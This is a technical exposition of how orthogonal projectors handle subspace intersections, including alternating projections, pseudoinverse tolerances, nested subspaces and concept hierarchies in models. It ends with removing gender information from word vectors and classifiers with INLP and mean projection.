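John von Neumann's method of alternating projections finds the intersection without inverting a matrix. It projects a vector onto N, then onto M, and repeats. After n rounds it has applied (PQ)ⁿ, which approaches the intersection projector Π as n grows. Vectors in both subspaces never change. For a pair of lines at angle θ, projecting from one line onto the other multiplies a vector's length by cosθ, so a vector that starts on M's line shrinks by a factor of cos²ⁿθ in n rounds. The worst case is a vector that starts on N's line, because the first projection leaves it unchanged and only the other 2n−1 shrink it. Reich and Zalas give the exact largest error as cos²ⁿ⁻¹θ, where θ is the Friedrichs angle.

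At 10 degrees, about 5% of the unwanted component remains after 100 rounds. Smaller angles are much worse:

| Angle | Norm of the inverse of P + Q on the pair | Error left after 100 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 3.4 | below 10⁻²⁹ | 5 |
| 10° | 66 | 4.8% | 99 |
| 1° | 6,600 | 97% | about 9,800 |
| 0.1° | 660,000 | 99.97% | about 980,000 |

Stopping early acts as a soft tolerance. After 100 rounds, pairs of directions less than about 5 degrees apart still keep more than half their length in the worst case, so they count as largely shared.

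A variant replaces PQ with the average (P + Q)/2. Its largest error after n rounds is (½ + ½cosθ)ⁿ, which is 47% at 10 degrees after 100 rounds. Reich and Zalas show that alternating projections are always faster for a vector that starts in M or N, provided the subspaces aren't perpendicular outside their intersection. But for a vector perpendicular to the bisector, averaging multiplies the length by (1 − cosθ)/2 each round, or 0.008 at 10 degrees. This is smaller than cos²θ when θ is below 60 degrees, so averaging is faster for such a vector.

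Alternating between the null spaces M⊥ and N⊥ converges no faster than alternating between M and N. *Halmos’ two projections theorem for Hilbert C∗-module operators* (Luo, Moslehian and Xu, 2019) cites a proof that both pairs have the same Friedrichs angle. If two classifiers have weight vectors 10 degrees apart, applying each null-space projector once leaves an error of up to cos 10°, or 98% of the input vector's length.

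### What a pseudoinverse cutoff does

The formula 2P(P + Q)†Q takes one step instead of thousands, but it has to invert the small eigenvalue 1 − cosθ. The inverse has norm 1/(1 − cosθ), which is about 66 at 10 degrees, and a small error in P + Q can grow by roughly that factor. Rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are around 10⁻¹⁶, so even a factor of 660,000 leaves about ten correct digits. Some 16-bit formats used to run language models round numbers by up to 0.4%, so a factor of 66 could ruin the answer.

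Rounding causes a second problem in directions perpendicular to both subspaces, where P + Q should have eigenvalue zero but a computer may find 10⁻¹⁶ and invert it to 10¹⁶. Software prevents this by treating every eigenvalue below some cutoff as zero. If the cutoff is larger than 1 − cosθ, the software also discards the small eigenvalue of the pair of lines, and the answer changes completely.

Let b be the unit vector along the bisector. After the cutoff, the pseudoinverse on this plane is bbᵀ/(1 + cosθ). Since Pb = cos(θ/2)u, Qb = cos(θ/2)w and 2cos²(θ/2) = 1 + cosθ, the formula becomes

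2P(P + Q)†Q = uwᵀ

instead of zero. At 10 degrees the switch happens when the cutoff passes 0.0152. The result isn't even a projector, because it sends w to u rather than leaving it unchanged.

The other formulas for Π switch too, but to different matrices and sometimes at different cutoffs. Here S = (I − P) + (I − Q) and K = P(I − Q), as before:

| Formula | Cutoff above which it counts the pair as shared | At 10° | Result on the pair |
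|---|---|---|---|
| 2P(P + Q)†Q | 1 − cosθ | 0.015 | uwᵀ, not a projector |
| I − SS† | 1 − cosθ | 0.015 | bbᵀ, the projector onto the bisector |
| P − KK† | sinθ | 0.174 | uuᵀ, the projector onto M's line |

The three formulas agree in exact arithmetic, but with a cutoff of 0.05, the first two count a pair of directions 10 degrees apart as shared and the third doesn't. The null-space version, I − SS†, is the best choice when we want a tolerance, because it still returns an orthogonal projector and is symmetric in M and N.

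Another way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small multiple of the identity to P + Q before inverting it. Luo and colleagues prove that P(P + Q + εI)⁻¹Q approaches half the intersection projector as ε shrinks to zero. With a fixed ε, the sudden switch becomes gradual. For a 10-degree pair, doubling the expression gives 0.06uwᵀ at ε = 0.001, 0.49uwᵀ at ε = 0.015 and 0.82uwᵀ at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, a direction that both subspaces share also shrinks, to 95% of its length. Conceptors, which a later section covers, deliberately use this kind of graded intersection.

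### Keeping the singular values near 1

The singular value decomposition of PQ lets us set the tolerance explicitly. It writes PQ as a sum of terms cosθᵢ uᵢwᵢᵀ, one for each principal angle θᵢ below 90 degrees, with uᵢ in M and wᵢ in N. We can then count a pair of directions uᵢ and wᵢ as shared if cosθᵢ is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.985, for example, keeps pairs that are within about 10 degrees of each other.

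Shcheblanov and Lemaître (2026), in *The vibrational spectrum of vitreous silica*, use this method to separate types of atomic motion in glass. They report that the computed singular values are "never strictly equal to 1", although some should be. They first find the dimension of the intersection by counting geometric constraints, then check that the expected number of singular values is close to 1. Their constraints define the subspaces exactly, so those values differ from 1 only because of rounding. There is no comparable count for concepts such as gender and occupation, and their subspaces also contain estimation error.

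After choosing the pairs, we must choose which directions to remove. The vectors uᵢ all lie in M and the vectors wᵢ all lie in N, so using either set favours one estimate. Sergazinov and colleagues use the leading singular vectors of ½(PQ + QP), which are the bisectors. Removing the bisector leaves 9% of the length of each original direction when the pair is 10 degrees apart, and 38% when it is 45 degrees apart. With a wide tolerance, we therefore find more shared directions but remove them less completely.

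They also argue that PQ separates shared from unshared directions better than the average (P + Q)/2, which earlier methods used. On a pair of lines at angle θ, the larger eigenvalue of the average is (1 + cosθ)/2, which is half as far from 1 as cosθ, the singular value of PQ. This makes clusters harder to see on a plot. But each value determines the other, so a tolerance stated in degrees selects the same pairs with either matrix.

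### Choosing the tolerance

Small errors in many coordinates can add up to a large angle. Suppose the true concept direction is a unit vector in 4,096 dimensions, and an estimate adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each coordinate. The noise vector has length 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64, which tilts the estimate by about 33 degrees. A second independent estimate tilts by the same amount in a nearly perpendicular direction, so the two estimates are about 45 degrees apart.

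A 10-degree tolerance would miss this shared direction, because the two estimates of it are 45 degrees apart. That is still far closer than the 82 degrees expected by chance for random 20-dimensional subspaces, so it is strong evidence that the two subspaces have something in common. Raising the tolerance recovers the direction, but only approximately. The bisector of the two estimates is still about 24 degrees from the true direction, and removing it leaves 41% of the true direction's length, which a new probe might well detect.

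An angle of 45 degrees can also separate two directions that really are different. *Angle-Based Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (2017) simulates two datasets that share one direction and also contain unshared directions 45 degrees apart. To tell the cases apart, we need to know the size of the estimation errors. The paper proves that if the two estimates of a shared subspace are off by at most θ₁ and θ₂, the angle between them is at most θ₁ + θ₂, as long as that sum is below 90 degrees. It estimates those errors by measuring how strongly the data vary in random directions outside the estimated signal. It counts a pair of directions as shared only if the angle between them is below both this error bound and the angles that random subspaces typically produce.

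The answer depends heavily on how many dimensions each estimate has. In the simulation, the correct numbers are two and three, and with those the method accepts the shared direction and rejects the 45-degree pair. With two and two, it finds nothing shared, because 79.6% of the shared signal is in the second dataset's third principal component. With three and three, the error bound is too loose to rule out the 45-degree pair. With two and four, the error bound is wider than the chance bound and gives no useful information.

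Sergazinov and colleagues instead estimate the error using artificial datasets in which the two subspaces have a controlled alignment based on the observed one. They add noise, estimate the subspaces again and measure how far the singular values of PQ could fall. Generating the two subspaces independently would underestimate the error, since random subspaces are nearly perpendicular. They count a direction as shared only if it passes both this test and the chance threshold.

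One test of the method used two kinds of genetic measurement from 167 colorectal tumours. An automatic rule first gave subspaces of 40 and 42 dimensions in a 167-dimensional space. By the method's formula, chance alone could then produce directions about 31 degrees apart, and the plot showed no clear clusters. Cutting both subspaces to 16 dimensions raised this chance threshold to about 54 degrees, and the method then found eight shared directions.

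Two competing methods each kept a ninth direction. The paper attributes this to a pair of directions 52 degrees apart, which passes the chance test but fails the test based on estimation error. A classifier misclassified the cancer subtype in 8.9% of cases using eight directions, compared with 7.2% and 7.8% using the nine from each competing method. The extra pair may therefore have carried some information about the subtype even though it didn't qualify as shared.

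A simple check on a concept subspace is to split the data in half, estimate the subspace from each half and compute the principal angles between the two estimates. If the estimates differ by 30 degrees, a tolerance of 5 degrees for comparing two concepts makes little sense. The check measures only random error, though. If every example in the data about nurses also mentions hospitals, both estimates will include the same accidental direction, and the angle between them will be small.

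## Commuting projectors and nested subspaces

If P and Q commute, meaning that PQ = QP, then PQ is the intersection projector, and we don't need a pseudoinverse to compute it. We can also remove the two subspaces in either order and get the same result.

### When the product is enough

PQ is an orthogonal projector exactly when P and Q commute. For the first half of the proof, suppose that PQ is an orthogonal projector. It is then symmetric, and since its transpose is QP, PQ = QP. For the second half, suppose that PQ = QP. Then PQ equals its own transpose, and

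(PQ)(PQ) = P(QP)Q = P(PQ)Q = PQ,

so PQ is an orthogonal projector. Its outputs lie in M because P acts last, and in N because PQ is also QP. Both projectors leave the vectors of M ∩ N unchanged, so PQ does too. It is therefore Π, the projector onto M ∩ N.

When P and Q don't commute, PQ isn't even an oblique projector. Baksalary and Trenkler prove this by writing both matrices in a basis of perpendicular unit vectors that begins with a basis of M:

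| Matrix | Top row of blocks | Bottom row of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| P | I, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Q | A, B | Bᵀ, D |
| PQ | A, B | 0, 0 |
| QP | A, 0 | Bᵀ, 0 |

The last two rows are equal only if B = 0. Since QQ = Q, the top left block of Q satisfies A = AA + BBᵀ. If PQ is any kind of projector, then AA = A, so BBᵀ = 0 and therefore B = 0.

Baksalary and Trenkler list 32 other conditions, each equivalent to PQ = QP. One that serves as a practical test is that the rank of PQ equals the dimension of M ∩ N. Another is that P + Q − PQ is the projector onto M + N.

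Equivalently, P and Q commute exactly when every principal angle between their subspaces is 0 or 90 degrees. In a plane where P and Q project onto two lines at angle θ, the matrix PQ − QP has rows (0, cs) and (−cs, 0), where c = cosθ and s = sinθ. This matrix is zero only if θ is 0 or 90 degrees. On the orthogonal complement of these planes, P and Q are diagonal in a common basis, so they commute there.

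In other words, M consists of M ∩ N plus some extra directions, N consists of M ∩ N plus some others, and the two sets of extra directions are perpendicular to each other. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) states the theorem in this form. We can then choose axes so that M and N each cover some of the coordinates, as in the four-dimensional example at the start. The three edits become products:

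| Edit | Matrix when PQ = QP |
|---|---|
| Keep M⊥ ∩ N⊥ | (I − P)(I − Q) |
| Remove M ∩ N | I − PQ |
| Remove M ∩ N⊥, protecting N | I − P(I − Q) |

PQ can be far from Π even when PQ − QP is small. For two lines, PQ − QP has norm cs, which is 0.17 at both 10 and 80 degrees. Π is zero at both angles, but PQ has norm 0.985 at 10 degrees and 0.17 at 80. The product is a reasonable approximation for nearly perpendicular subspaces, such as the random 20-dimensional ones discussed earlier, but it treats directions that nearly coincide as almost fully shared.

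### Nested subspaces

In the simplest case, M lies inside N, so their intersection is M. Q leaves every output of P unchanged, so QP = P, and transposing both sides gives PQ = P.

The difference Q − P is also an orthogonal projector in this case. It is symmetric, and

(Q − P)(Q − P) = Q − QP − PQ + P = Q − P.

Let P and Q be the orthogonal projectors onto M and N. If M lies inside N, then Q − P projects onto the part of N perpendicular to M and sends vectors in M to zero. Q − P is an orthogonal projector only if M lies inside N, according to a theorem in *Scalable variable selection for two-view learning tasks with projection operators*. If Q − P is an orthogonal projector, then x·(Q − P)x = |Qx|² − |Px|² is never negative. For x in M, Px = x, so Qx is at least as long as x, which is possible only if x is in N.

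Nesting splits every representation into three perpendicular parts:

x = Px + (Q − P)x + (I − Q)x.

If M is the first coordinate axis and N is the plane of the first two coordinates, the vector x = (5, 7, 4) splits into (5, 0, 0), (0, 7, 0) and (0, 0, 4). An edit can shrink any of these parts without changing the other two. For example, subtracting half of (Q − P)x from x gives (5, 3.5, 4).

Nesting also makes it impossible to erase M while protecting all of N, because N contains every vector in M. We can still protect M and erase the rest of N by removing the component given by Q − P.

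Estimated subspaces almost never nest exactly. For two lines at angle θ, Q − P has eigenvalues sinθ and −sinθ, so subtracting (Q − P)x from x can make x longer, by as much as 17% at 10 degrees. A clearly negative eigenvalue of Q − P is therefore a sign that M doesn't lie inside N. If we have good reason to believe the true subspaces are nested, we can project a basis of M onto N and use the span of the result instead of M.

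### Why removing the intersection is a clean edit

M ∩ N is nested in both M and N, whatever the angles between them. Shcheblanov and Lemaître point out that Π therefore commutes with both P and Q, even when P and Q don't commute with each other. Specifically, ΠP = PΠ = Π and ΠQ = QΠ = Π.

Attenuating the intersection replaces x with x − λΠx. If x is perpendicular to M, then Px = 0, so Πx = ΠPx = 0 and x doesn't change. The same holds if x is perpendicular to N. For any other x, the component in M changes from Px to Px − λΠx, so only the part of that component in the intersection shrinks.

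This guarantee doesn't hold if we use PQ in place of Π. In the earlier pair of planes, M is spanned by e₁ and e₂, and N is spanned by e₁ and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The vector x = e₃ is perpendicular to M, so the correct edit leaves it unchanged. But PQx is (0, 0.48, 0), so x − PQx is (0, −0.48, 1), which has a component in M that x didn't have.

### Removing two directions in sequence

Removing one direction and then another erases both concepts only if the directions are perpendicular or identical. For example, let g = e₁ = (1, 0), and let r = (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees from g. We start with e₂ = (0, 1), which has no component along g.

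Removing g therefore changes nothing. Removing r then subtracts 0.866r and leaves (−0.433, 0.25), which has a component of −0.433 along g, so the second removal introduces the component that the first was meant to eliminate. Removing r first and then g gives (0, 0.25), which still has a component of 0.22 along r.

Projecting onto the intersection of the orthogonal complements of g and r gives zero, because zero is the only vector in this plane perpendicular to both. Neither answer is therefore right. Repeating the two removals brings the vector closer to zero, but each further round only reduces it to a quarter of its length.

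The starting vector e₂ is the worst case. For directions at angle θ, the component along g that returns is at most cosθ sinθ times the length of the original vector. This is 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0.09 at 85 degrees, so the problem is minor for nearly perpendicular directions. Partial removal also reduces the dependence on order. With strength λ for both directions, the difference between the results of the two orders is λ² times the difference under full erasure, or a quarter as large at λ = ½.

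The returning component can carry information about the second concept. Suppose that r is the difference between the mean representations of two classes of that concept. Removing g changes this difference to (0, 0.866), and removing r then changes it to (−0.375, 0.217), which has length 0.433. The class means still differ, so by the equal-means theorem of Belrose and colleagues, a new linear probe can still predict the second concept, even though every edited representation has a zero component along r. The first concept doesn't have this problem if its class means differ by g, because the first removal makes them equal and the second keeps them equal.

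The solution is to replace r with its component perpendicular to g, which is (0, 0.866), before removing it. The two removals then commute, and together they remove the whole plane. *Scalable variable selection for two-view learning tasks with projection operators* uses this correction in an algorithm that picks input variables one at a time. At each step the algorithm needs the projector onto the vectors in M that are perpendicular to a unit vector x. The product P(I − xxᵀ) usually isn't a projector, so the algorithm uses Px instead of x:

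P − (1/α)(Px)(Px)ᵀ, where α = |Px|².

This gives the right subspace because any u in M has the same dot product with x as with Px. If α = 0, x is already perpendicular to M and the projector stays P. Each step subtracts one direction, which avoids computing a new pseudoinverse and helps the method handle datasets with more than a million samples.

In our example, P is the projector onto the complement of g, x is r, and α is 0.75. If r were only 10 degrees from g, α would be 0.03, and small errors in r would greatly change the direction removed second. For the gender classifiers in the next section, the order of removal doesn't matter when each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones.

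### Concepts as nested subspaces

Nested subspaces can represent a hierarchy, with the subspace for "dog" inside the subspace for "animal". In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026) train a model to represent each word or sentence by a subspace instead of a vector. Broader concepts get more dimensions. The intersection of two subspaces represents "and", their sum represents "or", and the orthogonal complement of a subspace represents "not".

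The number of dimensions is a whole number, so ordinary training by small steps can't adjust it. Moreira and colleagues therefore replace the projector with

X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where the columns of X are learned vectors and λ is a small positive constant, unrelated to the strength of an edit. A direction with singular value σ in X gets the eigenvalue σ²/(σ² + λ), which lies between 0 and 1. The model can thus add or drop a dimension gradually.

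To measure how much of M lies inside N, they divide the trace of PQ by the trace of P. For exact projectors, this is the average squared length that a unit vector of M keeps when projected onto N. It equals 1 only if M is nested in N. Unlike the cosine between two vectors, the score depends on the order of the concepts. If "dog" is a two-dimensional subspace of a ten-dimensional "animal" subspace, the score is 1 from dog to animal and 0.2 from animal to dog.

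Moreira and colleagues first tested the method on WordNet, a database that links English words to broader and narrower ones. The task was to rank true links above false ones after training on all the true links. For nouns, subspaces in 128 dimensions had a mean average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 98.6%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary 128-dimensional vectors. The comparison favours subspaces, because each word has a 128 × 128 matrix of learned numbers instead of 128 numbers. They could compress the subspaces up to fourfold with little loss.

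In a harder test, training included only some of the indirect links. With 10% of them available, subspaces scored 94.3 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the next best method scored 89.4. With 50% available, that method was slightly ahead, at 97.0 against 95.5. The inclusion score also agreed better with people's ratings of how far one noun is a kind of another, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across 2,163 noun pairs, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

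For sentences, the model learned to judge whether a premise implies a hypothesis. Its accuracy on the standard three-way test was 85.8%, barely above the 85.7% of a classifier that used ordinary vectors. The advantage appeared when Moreira and colleagues combined hypotheses without further training. They took 150 premises and built 600 pairs, with hypotheses such as "people are eating and people are sitting on the grass". The table gives the probability that a true combination scores above a false one, so 50% is chance:

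| Method | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors, four versions | 83–91% | 49–69% |
| Boxes, two versions | 90–92% | no representation of "not" |
| Subspaces, four versions | 95–97% | 90–96% |

The vector methods crudely substituted averaging for "and" and subtraction for "not". The test sentences may also be more regular than natural ones, because a language model wrote them.

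These results don't test exact intersections. Moreira and colleagues note that PQ equals the intersection projector Π only if P and Q commute, but they use the product anyway. Their error bounds compare the product of two softened projectors with PQ, not Π. Two lines 30 degrees apart intersect only at zero, but the trace of PQ is 0.75. The product is therefore a graded "and" that treats nearby directions as partly shared. This is probably an advantage, since exact intersections of learned subspaces would usually contain only zero.

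### Parent and child directions in existing models

Moreira and colleagues trained their model to nest its subspaces, so their results don't tell us whether ordinary models do anything similar. Most studies of ordinary models represent each concept by one vector. They look for a different sign of hierarchy, which *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) writes as

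(child − parent)·parent = 0.

The paper credits Park and colleagues with the idea that making a concept more specific shouldn't change the broader concept. The vector for "dog" would equal the vector for "mammal" plus a perpendicular vector for what distinguishes dogs from other mammals.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for this pattern in vision and language models. They represented each concept by the mean of its examples and took the parent-child pairs from WordNet. As a control, they replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept:

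| Average cosine | True parent | Random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Child and reference | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Child minus reference, and reference | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Child minus reference, and sibling minus reference | −0.30 | 0.73 |

We should expect the −0.71 for unrelated concepts, because if a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a − b and b is −1/√2. The pattern for true parents held at every layer, though the cosines for individual pairs varied around zero.

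Averaging alone could produce much of this pattern. If a parent's vector is the mean of its children's vectors, the differences between the children and the parent sum to zero, so their average dot product with the parent is also zero. If the children's vectors are also equally long and equally far apart, every difference is exactly perpendicular to the parent. With four such children, the cosine between two siblings' differences would be −0.33, close to the measured −0.30. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random concept isn't an average of the children.

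*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds the same perpendicular pattern in the output word vectors of Gemma, a Google language model, and, with more scatter, in vectors built only from counts of which words appear together. A model can therefore show the pattern without any special mechanism for hierarchies. The paper estimates each concept from a random 70% of the words below it in WordNet, so a parent and its child share many words. Pairing children with the wrong parents removes the pattern, but also removes most of that overlap.

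Mathematical concepts are a counterexample. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, didn't find the perpendicular pattern among 97 mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, in four language models. Each concept's vector was the mean representation of its own collection of texts minus the mean over all concepts. The pattern didn't appear even with the estimator that Park and colleagues had used.

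Gangloff also checked whether texts about a structure scored higher on the vectors of broader structures that include it than on those of unrelated structures equally far away. The texts did in 49 to 55% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related, but not which one included the other. The separate text collections may explain the difference from the WordNet results, although the kind of concept and the data preparation also differed.

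The models did represent inclusion in another form. A probe was trained on statements such as "x is an abelian group" and tested against near misses, in which x belonged only to a broader structure. It ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 98% in one with 32 billion. An edit based on Gangloff's concept vectors could therefore miss hierarchical information in the model.

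### Removing a child without its parent

Where the pattern does hold, it matters a great deal which direction we remove. Suppose that every pair matches the averages of Shang and colleagues exactly and that siblings are equally long. If the child has length 1, the parent is (0.72, 0) and the child is (0.72, 0.69). Removing a direction takes away these shares of each concept's squared length:

| Direction removed | Lost from parent | Lost from child | Lost from sibling |
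|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 52% | 100% | 14% |
| Child minus parent | 0% | 48% | 4% |
| Parent | 100% | 52% | 52% |

Removing the child's own direction also removes about half of the parent, because 0.72² is 0.52. Removing only the difference leaves the parent intact but turns the child into the parent. A model edited this way might still represent a dog as a mammal, but without the features that distinguish it from other mammals. Whether this counts as erasing "dog" depends on the purpose of the edit. These figures are predictions from angles, and Shang and colleagues didn't test how the edits affect a model's behaviour.

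A cosine of 0.72 also means that parent and child are 44 degrees apart, which is almost the worst angle for removing two directions in sequence. But the difference vector is perpendicular to the parent, so those two removals commute.

We can also restore nesting by giving each child concept a plane spanned by its parent's vector and its own difference vector. The parent's line lies inside this plane, so the broad concept is nested in the specific one. Moreira and colleagues nest the specific concept in the broad one because their subspaces represent sets of instances, and every dog is an animal. The planes here represent sets of features, and a dog has the features of a mammal plus some of its own.

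The planes for two siblings, such as "dog" and "cat", intersect exactly in their parent's line. Attenuating that intersection weakens "mammal" in both and leaves their difference vectors unchanged. But the projectors onto the planes don't commute, because the two difference vectors have a cosine of −0.30 instead of 0, so using PQ would also alter the difference vectors.

Shang and colleagues measured the angles after whitening, which rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions. Vectors that are perpendicular after whitening needn't be perpendicular before it. If whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, then (3, 1) and (3, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, but the original vectors have a cosine of 0.8. To remove one direction from a real model's representation and spare the other, we have to whiten the representation, project and then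 undo the whitening. In the model's own coordinates, the combined edit is generally an oblique projector.

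## Removing gender from word vectors by intersecting null spaces

A single direction such as "she" minus "he" captures only part of what word vectors encode about gender. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative null-space projection (INLP), which learns directions from labelled data and removes them one after another until no linear probe can predict gender. This leaves only the part of each vector that lies in the intersection of the probes' null spaces. Researchers have used INLP to remove concepts and to test whether models rely on them, and still compare new methods with it.

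### The algorithm

INLP starts with a set of representations and a label for each one, such as male or female. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the current representations.
2. Compute the projector onto the null space of the probe's weight matrix W.
3. Project every representation onto that null space.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. With two classes, W has one row, so each round removes one dimension. With k classes, W usually has k rows, so each round can remove up to k dimensions.

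One round is often not enough. In the earlier example of two classes with correlated noise, the best probe is right about 88% of the time. After we project out its direction, (2, −1), a new probe is still right about 65% of the time. The second round removes (1, 2), the only direction left in the plane.

### Why the projectors commute

Removing one direction after another can bring back part of the first, as the earlier order-of-removal example showed. INLP avoids this when each new probe is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the probes are perpendicular for two classes if the loss is convex and gradient training starts from zero weights.

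Let w₁ be the weights of the first probe. After the first projection, w₁·x = 0 for every representation x. The second probe's loss depends on its weights w only through w·x, so the gradient for each example is a multiple of x. Every training step therefore adds multiples of the projected representations to w. Since w starts at zero, the final weights w₂ are a weighted sum of these representations, which are all perpendicular to w₁, so w₁·w₂ = 0.

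The starting point matters because a component of w along w₁ doesn't affect predictions, so the gradient never changes it. A probe that starts with a component of 0.3 along w₁ also ends with one. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared length of the weights to the loss, also solves this. The best penalised probe has no component along w₁, because having one would raise the penalty without improving any prediction. Convexity matters less. The gradient is a multiple of x for any differentiable loss of this kind, but a convex loss also ensures that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

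Let R₁ and R₂ be the orthogonal projectors onto the lines through w₁ and w₂. Because the lines are perpendicular, R₁R₂ = R₂R₁ = 0, and the two null-space projectors multiply to

(I − R₁)(I − R₂) = I − R₁ − R₂ + R₁R₂ = I − R₁ − R₂.

The paper's appendix has a minus sign before R₁R₂, which doesn't change anything because the term is zero. Multiplying in the other order gives the same result, so the projectors commute and their product projects onto the intersection of the two null spaces. The same argument works for every later round.

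The code uses the null-space identity described earlier instead of multiplying the projectors. The identity also gives the correct intersection when the probes aren't perpendicular, which can happen if training starts from random weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues also bound how much one round can change the distance between two representations. Removing the probe's direction reduces the squared distance by exactly the squared difference between their components along that direction. Two words at distance 5 whose components differ by 3 end up at distance 4, while words with equal components stay equally far apart. These losses add up over rounds. If the first two words instead differed by only 0.5 along each of 35 perpendicular directions, removing all 35 would also reduce their distance from 5 to about 4.

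### The experiment on GloVe vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on the GloVe word vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" along the "he" minus "she" direction as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased. A third class contained 7,500 words with almost no component in that direction. They held out 30% of the data for testing and ran 35 rounds with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap.

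Before the edit, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Afterwards its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so most of the gender information was still available to a nonlinear classifier.

The choice of nonlinear classifier can greatly change this result. Ravfogel and colleagues report that after INLP, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, did no better than chance at predicting gender. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) repeated the experiment in *Shielded Representations*, and the same type of classifier reached 94.4% accuracy. So one nonlinear classifier's failure is weak evidence that the gender information is gone.

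INLP removes more directions than the earlier method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and it learns them from data. To separate the two effects, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man" and "mary" minus "john". A linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time after the learned edit and 80.7% after the hand-picked one. The hand-picked set included "she" minus "he", the direction that defined the labels, so words at opposite ends of that direction evidently differ in many other ways too.

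Other tests gave mixed results. When an algorithm sorted the most biased words into two clusters, the clusters matched the gender labels perfectly before the edit and hardly at all afterwards. But a profession's nearest neighbours still largely reflected its original bias, and the correlation between that bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. One reason is that a word like "chemist" can remain close to other scientific words that were also male-biased.

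After the edit, the nearest neighbour of "robert" changed from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" changed from "anna" to "hagia". Without their gender component, these first names moved towards words that often appear beside them.

The projection also made the vectors better at predicting how similar people find two words, a task unrelated to gender. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation between those ratings and the similarity of the vectors rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Scores on three other similarity tests rose by 0.04 to 0.10. This was surprising, because a projection can only discard information. Ravfogel and colleagues guessed that many words have a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, but they left the question open.

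### Predicting professions from biographies

A more practical test used 393,423 short online biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the profession. For each profession, they calculated the share of each gender's biographies that the classifier got right, then subtracted one share from the other. The gender gap is the root mean square of these differences over all professions.

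They removed gender from the representations and then retrained only the final linear layer. In each round, they trained the gender probe on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because a probe might still tell male nurses from female ones even when no linear probe can predict gender across the whole dataset.

| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
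|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Summed FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

For BERT, an early language model from Google, the edit reduced the gap by almost half and accuracy by nearly six percentage points, but it removed up to 300 of the representation's 768 dimensions. The correlation between the gap in each profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.883 to 0.470.

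Another test varied how strongly the protected attribute was correlated with the task, which was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. The attribute was whether the tweet's author wrote in African American or Standard American English. When the two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from using dialect as a shortcut, which the edit was meant to prevent. But 67% is well below the 76% that the original classifier reached on the balanced tweets, so INLP must have removed useful information as well.

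The learned directions suggest where the damage comes from. In the FastText vectors, the words closest to the first direction were "his" and "he" at one end and "herself" and "she" at the other. The tenth had the numbers 82, 92, 91 and 86 at one end and "ASP.NET" and "Twilight" at the other. Ravfogel and colleagues couldn't tell whether directions like the tenth reflect subtle differences between men's and women's biographies or noise.

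### A single projection instead of 35

Haghighatkhah and colleagues argue that INLP removes far more than necessary. Their alternative, mean projection, removes the difference between the two class means in one step. In the earlier two-dimensional example, mean projection deletes only the first coordinate, whereas two rounds of INLP delete everything.

They trace the problem to the SVM, which separates two classes by the widest gap. That gap depends mainly on the points closest to the boundary, so the rest of the data has little influence on the direction removed, even though every point affects the class means. The equal-means theorem of Belrose and colleagues implies that INLP can satisfy the loss-based definition of guardedness only once the span of the directions it removes contains the difference between the class means.

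The two methods are closely related. If a logistic probe starts from zero and the classes are equally large, its first full gradient step points exactly along the difference between the class means, so stopping there gives mean projection. Further training improves the probe's predictions by accounting for the noise, which turns the weights away from the mean difference.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiment. With two classes, one mean projection reduced linear accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match it. With three classes, mean projection removed two directions and reached 34.2%, where guessing gives 33.3%. INLP took 12 rounds to get to 34.9%. This table compares the original vectors with the results of each method:

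| Measure | Original | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear accuracy on gender | not given | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Changed neighbours of 40 random words | – | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Changed neighbours of 23 names | – | 56 | 24 |
| SimLex-999 correlation | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |
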